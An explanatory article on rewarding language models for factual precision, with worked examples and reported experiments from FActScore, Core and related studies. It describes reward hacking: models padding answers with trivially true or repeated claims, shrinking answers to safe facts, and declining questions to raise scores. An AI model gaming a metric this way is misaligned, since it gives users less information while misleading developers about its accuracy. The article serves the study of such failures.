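# Trading informativeness for factual precision when models are rewarded for accurate claims

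## How does a claim-level accuracy reward work?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities learnt from an enormous body of writing. They answer questions on almost any subject, but they state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as facts. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model further using a reward. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

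Correct answers are easy to reward in mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare a result with the known solution or run the code. Long open-ended answers, such as biographies, have no answer key. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) points out that there is no precise and consistent way to verify them, and that a language model judges their overall accuracy poorly because it hallucinates too. A claim-level accuracy reward works around this by splitting the answer into short statements, checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and rewarding the model for the share that the source supports. A model can raise that share by knowing more, but also by saying less or keeping to what is obvious, which is why accuracy and informativeness conflict.

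### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the model replies with the five sentences below.

| Sentence in the answer | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, was a physicist and chemist. | 4 | 4 |
| She studied at the Sorbonne and married Pierre Curie in 1895. | 3 | 3 |
| The couple discovered polonium and radium in 1898. | 3 | 3 |
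| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | 2 | 2 |
| She died in Paris in 1936, had three daughters and wrote to her sister every Sunday. | 4 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 16 | 12 |

The first step is extraction, in which a second language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. A claim is one short statement that a reader could check by itself, such as "Marie Curie was a chemist". The reward uses claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence can contain both true and false information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. How finely to divide a sentence is partly subjective. When human experts revised the automatic lists in that study, they split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A stricter extractor might have counted "won the Nobel Prize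 in Physics" and "in 1903" separately, for a total of 18.

The next step is to check each claim against evidence. In the automatic version of FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced, a search component retrieves five passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. A language model then reads the passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?", and its answer becomes the claim's label. The model and the evidence source together are called the verifier, and a claim that the evidence backs is called a supported claim.

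The reward is based on factual precision, S/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number of supported ones. Here T is 16 and S is 12, so factual precision is 12/16 = 0.75. Every claim carries the same weight, so the claim that Curie was a chemist counts as much as the claim that she won a second Nobel Prize.

The detail level is S, the number of supported claims, which is 12 in this case. Recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. It is much harder to measure, because someone first has to decide what belongs in the answer. (F1@K, a metric that combines precision with a stand-in for recall, uses a fixed target number of supported claims instead.) Factual precision does not penalize omissions, so an answer can have high precision and low recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that covers her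 parents, her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but stops without explaining how she regained her place in the line and became queen.

### What "unsupported" covers

Three of the four rejected claims about Curie are errors. She died in 1934, in a sanatorium in the French Alps, and she had two daughters. The fourth claim, that she wrote to her sister every Sunday, may be true, but an encyclopedia article is unlikely to settle it. The verifier gives it the same label as the wrong date of death. Min and colleagues define their "not supported" label the same way, to cover both contradiction and the absence of any evidence.

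How often each case arises depends on the search. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers on a range of subjects with the results of a Google search for each claim. The annotators judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, so the evidence contradicted only nine of the 144 claims it did not support. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned "a systematic review" without identifying it. The annotators also saw only titles, links and short snippets, and someone who read the full pages would presumably have settled more claims. Min and colleagues ran a similar check on a small scale. They searched the whole web for evidence for 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and found support for three.

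The choice of source can change the score a great deal. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, first scored biographies against web search results and then checked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. A factual precision of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which source the verifier used. A human audit in the same study found that the verifier also makes outright mistakes. In training, the reward favours claims that a particular verifier can confirm, so most of the rewarded claims will be true, but many true claims will go unrewarded.

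### FActScore and its successors

FActScore introduced the measure in the form that most later work uses. A model's score is the average of S/T over the prompts it answers, excluding those where it abstains (declines to answer).

FActScore excludes abstentions, which affects the original results. Human annotators gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a score of 42.5%, and ChatGPT 58.3%. InstructGPT almost never abstained, whereas ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts. If each abstention counted as zero, the scores would be 42.3% and 50.0%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink by about half. Neither convention is obviously right. Declining to invent a life for an obscure person is often sensible, but excluding abstentions means a model can raise its FActScore without getting more facts right.

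Min and colleagues warn that a model may score higher if it abstains too often or writes fewer facts, even where nobody wants that behaviour. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. Their comparison of small open models shows why the number of claims matters. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. That works out to roughly seven supported claims per biography for Alpaca and eighteen for Vicuna.

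Human annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant" if it did not bear on the request or only elaborated on something false. These claims counted toward the total but not as supported. One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia yielded eight claims: four supported, two unsupported, and two irrelevant ones stating that certain programmes were television shows. Automatic scoring dropped this label and returns only true or false, so it can count a correct but irrelevant claim as true.

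Later methods changed which claims are extracted and where the evidence comes from. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) went beyond biographies, added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones, and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. VeriScore (Song et al.) extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction, and searches Google for each one, retrieving up to ten results. VeriScore is still used, now with newer models. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main metric and runs it with GPT-5.

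### From a score to training

A score only describes answers. To change the model, developers feed it into training in one of two ways.

The older method works offline, from a fixed collection of ranked pairs. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten short biographies of each person in their training set and computed the FActScore of each one. For each person, they took all 45 possible pairs of biographies, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and discarded ties. *FLAME* (2024) describes building pairs the same way. Much of the appeal is that no human has to read the biographies. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for each one, according to figures that Tian and colleagues cite.

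The developer then trains the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) devised for human judgements. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, and the update is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO receives only the ranking, so a pair that scored 0.75 and 0.74 carries the same label as a pair that scored 0.75 and 0.20. Developers can filter out the close calls, as Chen and colleagues did by requiring a gap of more than 0.1. The pairs are also fixed in advance, so as training proceeds, the model may no longer write the kind of answer they contain.

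Reinforcement learning avoids the staleness by scoring new answers as the model produces them. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a small group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four biographies of Curie score 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55, the average is 0.70, and the scores differ from it by +0.20, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely in proportion to those differences, so the size of the gaps matters as well as the order. (The original version also divides the differences by the spread of the group's scores.)

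A claim-level reward is slow to compute, and the verifier has to check answers about as fast as the model generates them. The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues trained on roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so verification alone would have taken about three weeks if the answers were checked one at a time. They rebuilt the software to check claims in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

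Both routes normally include a brake. Tian and colleagues explain the reason: a model that maximises a reward without restraint tends to exploit the quirks of the scoring procedure, and its score climbs while its behaviour departs from what the developer wanted. That is the general pattern behind reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood just before this stage of training:

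reward − β × log (probability of the answer now ÷ probability under the reference model)

The average of the logarithm over answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called a KL penalty. The constant β sets its strength. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, an answer that became ten times more likely through training loses about 0.09 under this formula. In the Curie biography, that is equivalent to about one and a half claims. DPO builds the same restraint into its loss function, while GRPO adds it as a separate term.

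Developers sometimes train without a KL penalty, which would otherwise discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, reports main experiments with no KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the objective then contains no reference to the starting model. When the penalty is used, it measures only distance from the starting model, so it penalizes a model for becoming more accurate as well as for merely becoming terse.

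### Preference between whole answers

The pipeline described so far doesn't measure whether people would want to read the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which predates claim counting, provides a separate signal that does. People see two complete answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to thousands of these choices, so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a large difference means one answer is almost certain to be preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards.

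DPO came out of this tradition as a way to learn directly from human choices, without first fitting a reward model. Tian and colleagues kept the algorithm but ranked the pairs by a claim count instead of human choice. The same algorithm can thus train a model to be precise or to be liked, depending on who or what ranks the pairs.

Researchers also use preference to test a model after training. Human comparisons are slow, so they often use another language model as the judge and report a win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of the base model, the same model before factuality training. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with a standard set of instructions for comparing how well two answers serve the request. The win rate captures qualities that S/T leaves out, such as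 whether the answer addresses the question. But it doesn't measure truth, because the judge does not look up each claim, and it reflects any biases the judge has.

Factual precision and the judge's preference can conflict. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to imitate its own most precise answers, then applied DPO to pairs ranked by factual precision. Across six sets of test questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%. The detail level also rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7 supported claims per answer, so the model had not simply stopped making claims. Yet the judge preferred the new answers only 37.8% of the time.

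## Why does saying less raise the score?

Factual precision is an average, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being right is higher than the average so far. A doubtful claim therefore lowers the expected score of a mostly correct answer, even when the claim is more likely to be right than wrong. Leaving the claim out isn't penalized, because S/T has no term for omissions.

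### The marginal rule

Suppose an answer makes T claims, and on average the verifier will support E of them. The expected precision is E/T. Now add one more claim, which the verifier will support with probability p. The expected precision changes by

(E + p)/(T + 1) − E/T = (p − E/T)/(T + 1)

Adding a claim raises the answer's expected precision if p, the claim's chance of passing, is greater than E/T, the answer's current expected precision, and lowers it if p is smaller. For example, adding a claim with an 80% chance of passing lowers the expected precision of an answer that is currently at 0.90.

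As a model improves, a claim needs a higher chance of being true to raise the score, so the reward increasingly discourages uncertain detail. If the model's answers average 0.45, adding a claim with a 60% chance of being true raises the expected score. Once training has lifted the average to 0.70, adding the same claim lowers it.

If a model adds claims in order from most to least certain, each new claim is less certain than the average of those before it, so it lowers the average. Expected precision is therefore highest when the model makes only its surest claim.

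GRPO reinforces answers that score above average, so brief answers become more common if they tend to score well. The model doesn't need to work out why brevity helps or have a usable estimate of p.

### Six claims under four rewards

For example, a model that knows a little about a chemist could make six claims about her, with these invented probabilities of being true: she was a chemist (0.98), she was Norwegian (0.95), she taught at a university (0.90), she was born in the 1890s (0.80), she won a particular medal (0.60) and she died in 1961 (0.40). The table gives the expected reward for making only the first claim, the first two, and so on, with the best value in each column in bold.

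| Claims made | Probability of the last one | Expected S | S/T | S/(T+1) | +1 / −1 per claim | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | **0.980** | 0.490 | 0.96 | **0.980** |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 0.965 | 0.643 | 1.86 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.83 | 0.943 | 0.708 | 2.66 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.63 | 0.908 | **0.726** | 3.26 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4.23 | 0.846 | 0.705 | **3.46** | 0.402 |
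| 6 | 0.40 | 4.63 | 0.772 | 0.661 | 3.26 | 0.161 |

In the row for four claims, the probabilities add up to 3.63, so on average 3.63 claims are supported and 0.37 are unsupported. Plain precision is 3.63/4 = 0.908. The smoothed form divides by one more than the number of claims, which gives 3.63/5 = 0.726. A reward that adds a point for each supported claim and subtracts one for each unsupported claim has an expected value of 3.63 − 0.37 = 3.26. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the verifier finds no error in the answer and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the chance that all four claims pass, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.670.

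A model can expect the highest plain precision if it makes only one safe claim, such as "she was a chemist." The same is true of the all-or-nothing reward, because another claim can only add a chance of error. If an empty answer counts as correct, it scores higher still, because it always earns a full 1 while even a safe claim could be wrong.

The point-counting reward leads to the longest answer, with five claims, because its threshold for adding a claim doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. A claim with probability p of being supported adds 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. Developers can change this threshold by changing the penalty. If each unsupported claim loses c points, adding a claim raises the expected score when p exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 3 therefore sets the threshold at 0.75, and the answer with the highest expected score has four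 claims.

Only the last column assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The other columns don't, because expected values add up either way. Real errors cluster. If the model has confused the chemist with someone of the same name, most of the six claims will be wrong together. Clustering makes a flawless answer more likely than the product of the individual probabilities, but never more likely than the least likely claim in the answer. With all six claims, that limit is 0.40, so one claim would still be the best choice.

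Chen and colleagues explain the pull toward short answers slightly differently. They argue that producing one correct fact is much easier than producing 50 without a mistake, although both earn perfect precision. They are right about perfect scores, since 50 independent claims that each have a 98% chance of being correct will all be correct only 36% of the time. But expected precision is still 0.98, so length alone doesn't lower the average. Average precision falls because the claims a model adds later are usually less certain than its first ones.

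Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by three commercial systems, and found that precision was markedly worse in the later parts for all three. They suggest that the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in the training text, and that early errors lead to later ones. So a model can raise its score by stopping sooner, even if it doesn't select its surest claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure in its own training experiments.

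### What the +1 changes

Chen and colleagues put the 1 in S/(T + 1) to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the 1 also favors longer answers. If P is the precision S/T, then S/(T + 1) equals P × T/(T + 1), which grows with T when P stays the same. At a precision of 0.90, one claim earns 0.45 on average, five earn 0.75 and twenty earn 0.86.

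In effect, every answer carries one extra unsupported claim, so a one-claim answer can't score above 0.5. A further claim now raises the score if p exceeds the current smoothed score, which is always lower than the current precision. After three claims about the chemist, precision is 0.943 but the smoothed score is 0.708, so the fourth claim, at 0.80, raises the score to 0.726. The fifth, at 0.60, would lower it.

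This protection weakens quickly as answers get longer. The base model in Chen and colleagues' experiments made about 46 claims per answer, and roughly half were supported. Doubling that number at the same precision would add only about 0.005 to the reward. The +1 should prevent one-line answers but does little to stop a long answer from slowly losing detail.

The training evidence on this point is mixed. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer when Chen and colleagues used smoothed precision as the only reward. But supported claims on biographies fell from 12.1 to 10.9 in Amatya and colleagues' much shorter run with the same term.

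### Padding an answer with safe claims

A safe claim raises precision even if it adds no information, so a model can also score well by writing more without conveying more. Adding four statements that are certain to pass, such as "she was a person", to the six claims about the chemist raises expected precision from 0.772 to (4.63 + 4)/10 = 0.863. Adding four rewordings of "she was a chemist" instead raises it to 0.855.

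Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also prompted GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and paraphrase it several times. It replied that he is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league.

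Claim extraction does not reliably remove such repetition. Amatya and colleagues show a VeriScore list that describes one woman as "a community leader" and then as "an community leader". The verifier counted both claims as supported. For the singer Mindy Smith, the extractor turned bare song titles into claims, and the verifier accepted those too.

Even an informative claim can be filler, meaning that it is supported but does not help to answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers point out that a model could recite the same Wikipedia article for every question and score highly on both precision and detail.

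How much a model gains from padding its answer with safe claims depends on the reward. Under point-counting, the gain has no limit, since every safe claim adds almost a full point. Smoothed precision rewards padding slightly more than plain precision does, because padding also reduces the effect of the +1. The all-or-nothing reward gives nothing for padding, because adding four certain claims doesn't change the chance of a flawless answer.

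A model can meet a minimum length without being informative. By default, the FActScore software lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A model could avoid this penalty by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

Some scoring models give higher scores when text that makes no factual claim is added. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested metrics that rate a summary against its source document. Appending stock phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of several of these metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one example, which they describe as hand-picked, adding a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document raised the score from 0.33 to 0.76. Scores from a prompted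 GPT-4o-mini barely changed when the phrases were added.

These were mostly small models trained to score consistency, while claim-level rewards generally use prompted language models or purpose-built verifiers to check one claim at a time. The result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that developers should test a verifier with empty phrases before training a model against it.

### Core's filter

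Core, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, runs between extraction and verification. It selects a subset of the extracted claims, and the verifier checks only those.

The selection starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", "breathes" or "is famous". A language model trained to judge how far one statement supports another estimates the probability of each extracted claim given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability:

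w = −log P(claim | obvious statements)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely given the obvious statements has a weight of 0.05, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, provided that no claim in the set follows from another. Of "she was a chemist" and "she was a Norwegian chemist", it can keep only one, normally the more specific. Core also drops claims that follow directly from the obvious statements, and it limits how many selected claims may misstate the sentence they came from.

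The weights also lower the score of an answer that lists every alternative. If a model writes that a coin lands heads and tails, an extractor may produce two claims, "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". One of them must be true, so the precision is 50%. Core selects the combined claim instead, which is false, so the score is 0.

Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by training two models to write biographies that stated the obvious or repeated easy facts. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker one from 2019. The table compares the scores of these biographies with those of ordinary biographies by Mistral.

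| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, stating the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeating itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, stating the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeating itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 beats ordinary Mistral by 28 points even though its text conveys almost nothing. GPT-2 does poorly at repetition, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model has to generate a true claim about a person before repeating it can raise its score.

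In a second test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

The filter also affects ordinary answers. On medical questions, where the base metric was SAFE, the score for ordinary Mistral answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The answers may have contained many safe claims, or the filter may have removed claims it should have kept; the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because Jiang and colleagues trained their models directly on examples of padding, the tests show that padding can raise FActScore, but not how readily a model discovers this when the score is the reward.

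Core leaves two gaps. A surprising claim can still be off topic, like most facts about immigration law in a biography of Leon Wildes, so Jiang and colleagues add a separate relevance check. Core also doesn't penalize brevity. It changes which claims count, but the score still measures precision, so an answer with one informative, supported claim scores 100%. The marginal rule applies to the claims that remain.

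### Why the shorter answer wins the pair

Offline training meets the same problem in a different form: the more precise answer in a DPO pair tends to be the shorter one.

The chemist example shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose one answer makes only the first three claims and another makes all six. The shorter answer is more precise whenever more of the first three claims are supported than of the last three. With the probabilities above, and assuming independence, the shorter answer is more precise about 73% of the time, the two tie 23% of the time, and the longer answer is more precise less than 4% of the time. If the developers discard ties, as Tian and colleagues did, the shorter answer is preferred in 95% of the remaining pairs.

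The label applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify the claims that failed. In this example, length predicts the label almost perfectly and is much easier to learn than which facts about obscure chemists are reliable. Chen and colleagues warn that accurate answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, and that a model trained with DPO can learn from this difference to write much shorter answers.

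To address this, they matched the lengths of the answers in each pair. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, considered only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision. About 3,700 of the 4,000 prompts had a qualifying pair, and they dropped the rest.

The imitation stage before DPO trained on the most precise of ten answers without matching their lengths, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO with matched lengths then raised it to 25.7. We would expect this pattern if matching lengths kept the model from raising its score by saying less, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two stages differ in other ways.

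Picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch of ten also favours short answers by chance. If every claim has an 80% chance of passing, expected precision is 0.80 at any length, but all the claims pass in 64% of two-claim answers and only about 1% of twenty-claim answers. Short answers have more variable scores, so they are more likely to score highest in the batch.

Matching answers by length does not control for how informative they are. Of two 300-word answers, the one with safer or vaguer claims will usually have higher precision.

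### Answers with no claims

When an answer contains no claims, S/T is 0/0, so someone has to decide what score to give it. That choice affects both the published score and what a model learns.

If an empty answer scores 0, the model should always guess rather than say nothing, because any claim with some chance of passing raises its expected score. If an empty answer scores 1, on the grounds that it contains no errors, it ties with a perfect answer and outscores every other. If it scores something in between, the model should answer only when it expects its best answer to score higher than that. For example, with plain precision and a score of 0.7 for an empty answer, the model should answer only if its surest claim has more than a 70% chance of passing.

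Another option is to exclude empty answers, as FActScore does with abstentions. The marginal rule then applies to whole prompts, so a model raises its average by declining any prompt on which it expects to score below that average. The gain can be large because precision varies so much between subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most commonly mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. A model that answered one prompt of each kind would average 48%. If it declined the prompt about the rarer person, it would score 80% if the empty answer were excluded and 40% if it counted as 0.

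In training, by contrast, an answer without a score can't enter a preference pair. If the developers also leave it out of a GRPO group, the algorithm neither encourages nor discourages it.

Amatya and colleagues show how much a published precision figure can depend on whether answers without claims are counted as 0 or excluded. One method they tested, FAITH, trains on very short answers, and the resulting model gave answers of a few words even when asked for long ones. On a set of general factual requests, its precision was 0.101 with claimless answers counted as 0 and 0.781 with them excluded. The ratio of those figures implies that only about one answer in eight contained any claim.

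The smoothed form S/(T+1) gives an empty answer 0, so it doesn't reward silence, but it doesn't reward an honest admission of ignorance either. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this term and prompted it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The output began with a sentence admitting that the model might have no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do, the names of several famous ones, and an apology for knowing nothing about Suarez. Its factuality term was 0.93, which requires at least thirteen supported claims. The first sentence alone would presumably have scored 0.

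## What did models do when trained on such rewards?

A model in training may never reach the answers that score best by this arithmetic. It starts from the answers it already writes, and training may stop long before they shrink to one safe claim. In published experiments, the number of supported claims per answer rose in some runs, barely changed in others, and fell by half in still others.

### Ranked pairs in 2023

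Tian and colleagues trained small models from Meta's open Llama family on pairs of answers ranked by FActScore. The training questions covered 296 well-known people and 150 medical conditions, and the test questions covered 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer. For Llama 1 and Llama 2, the "before" model had learnt to imitate all the sampled answers, regardless of their ranking. Llama-2-Chat had already been trained on human preferences.

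| Model | Questions | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Biographies | 13.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 1 | Medical | 10.8 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 | Biographies | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | Medical | 11.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Biographies | 19.0 | 19.9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Medical | 9.6 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

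The number of errors fell in every row, while the number of correct facts fell only in the last row, and only slightly. Llama 1's biographies got shorter, from about 26 facts to 19, because they contained fewer errors, not fewer correct facts.

This result is better than the incentive to say less would suggest, especially as the researchers did not match the lengths of the answers in each pair. The setup may have helped, because the answers were single short paragraphs that could not get much shorter, and the people were well known, so the models probably had true facts to replace false ones. Tian and colleagues did not test either explanation.

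They also tried a score that needs no outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. On biographies, training on this score reduced the number of correct facts from 13.8 to 10.6 for Llama 1 and from 12.2 to 11.3 for Llama 2, although errors fell as well. On medical questions, Llama 1 produced more correct facts but also more incorrect ones. Errors can increase because a model may repeat the same wrong answer 20 times, which gives the wrong claim a high score.

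Human checkers confirmed that the FActScore-trained Llama 1 had improved, rating 58% of the facts in its biographies correct before training and 85% after. The sentences also became simpler and less conversational, and some biographies presented accurate facts out of chronological order.

### An all-or-nothing reward with no brake

Later experiments used reinforcement learning, which gives a model more chances to learn that shorter answers get higher rewards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Peking University and the technology company Xiaomi, describes one of the clearest cases of this.

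They trained two small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Some of the training questions had short answers, including mathematical problems that were deliberately unanswerable. Others asked about a long document that the model could read. A third group asked for open-ended answers from memory, and only the verifier saw the source documents. For long answers, the reward was

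A − 0.2 × F − 0.2 × D

where A is the all-or-nothing reward, decided by a judge model. F is 1 if the text is garbled or pointlessly repetitive. D measures thinness: 1 for an answer that only just covers the question, 0.5 for one with some additional information and 0 for a rich one. The researchers removed the KL penalty.

In the first of two variants, the judge checked only the final answer. In the second, the model also condensed its reasoning into a short summary, and the judge checked that. The table shows results on questions about a supplied document (the FACTS Grounding benchmark), on biographies, and on LongFact, questions that call for long factual answers. The paper gives the number of claims and the share that are correct. Because it pools that share over all answers, multiplying the two gives the average number of supported claims.

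| Test | Training | MiMo: claims | MiMo: correct | MiMo: supported | Qwen: claims | Qwen: correct | Qwen: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | None | 14.2 | 85.2% | 12.1 | 8.5 | 83.6% | 7.1 |
| | Answer only | 6.2 | 95.4% | 5.9 | 4.5 | 92.6% | 4.2 |
| | With summary | 5.4 | 94.0% | 5.1 | 4.2 | 93.1% | 3.9 |
| Biographies | None | 19.7 | 19.1% | 3.8 | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
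| | Answer only | 9.6 | 32.7% | 3.1 | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| | With summary | 11.3 | 27.2% | 3.1 | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact | None | 23.3 | 84.7% | 19.7 | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | Answer only | 15.9 | 90.5% | 14.4 | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| | With summary | 15.9 | 91.2% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

Claim accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons with the base model, and the number of supported claims fell in eleven of them. In the answer-only variant, the number of supported claims in Qwen's answers to LongFact questions fell by almost half, from 20.3 to 10.8. The exception was Qwen's biographies in the summary variant, where supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 even though the total number of claims halved.

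Models seem to lose more correct content when less of their original answer was wrong. About 12 of the 17 claims in Qwen's original biographies were false or unsupported, so the model could cut many claims and still keep the correct ones. On LongFact, nine in ten of its claims were already correct, and it dropped about eleven claims per answer, of which between nine and ten were correct. The questions about a supplied document are perhaps the most worrying case, because MiMo dropped half its supported claims even though the facts were in the document it was given.

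The biography scores are hard to interpret because the evaluation counted an answer with no claims as fully correct. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography questions, and MiMo about 20%. The share of Qwen's biographies without any error rose from 5% to 44%, but if every refusal counted as correct, refusals account for about 30 of those 44 points. In that case, about 20% of the biographies it did write were free of errors, which is still a clear improvement on 5% but much smaller than the rise to 44%. The reported refusal rates can't apply to every variant if all refusals counted as correct, because MiMo's summary variant scored only 10%. The biography and LongFact tests also had just 100 questions each, so modest differences between the two variants may be noise.

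### Why a 0.2 penalty is weak

The penalty for thin answers was supposed to prevent this shrinkage, but it was too small. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing and errors are independent, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time and loses 0.2 for thinness, so its expected reward is 0.75. A fifteen-claim answer incurs no penalty, but all fifteen claims pass only 46% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.46. The penalty would have to be about 0.5 for the two expected rewards to be equal, and higher for a model with less reliable claims.

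In general, a penalty of 0.2 offsets at most a 20-percentage-point drop in the chance of a flawless answer. It matters when the model can write both a sparse and a detailed answer with almost no risk of error, which a small model writing from memory can rarely do.

Refusing may have scored even higher. Under the judge's instructions, disclaimers need no support, so a plain "I don't know" should pass the accuracy check. It would score 0.8 even with the full penalty for thinness. A rich answer does better on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no error. With 17 claims, each would need about a 98.7% chance of being correct.

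In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the all-or-nothing term without a thinness penalty. Claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to 8.6 for a Llama model that had learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Both models also covered fewer points on a checklist of what each answer should contain. In early runs, the Llama model's answers collapsed within a few training steps, so the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

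### Caution came before correctness

*Enhancing Reliability* also tracks how MiMo's answers changed during training, using TriviaQA, a collection of short quiz questions. In the first 40 steps, the share of wrong answers dropped steeply while the share of correct answers hardly rose. Correct answers became more common only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off. The researchers conclude that a model learns to avoid wrong answers before it improves at giving correct ones.

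That order makes sense because refusing is a single behaviour that works on every hard question, and the short-answer reward gave 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a mistake. Getting more answers right requires the model to recall particular facts more reliably, one subject at a time. Still, MiMo's accuracy on TriviaQA had risen from 36.5% to between 43% and 46% by the end of training, depending on the variant.

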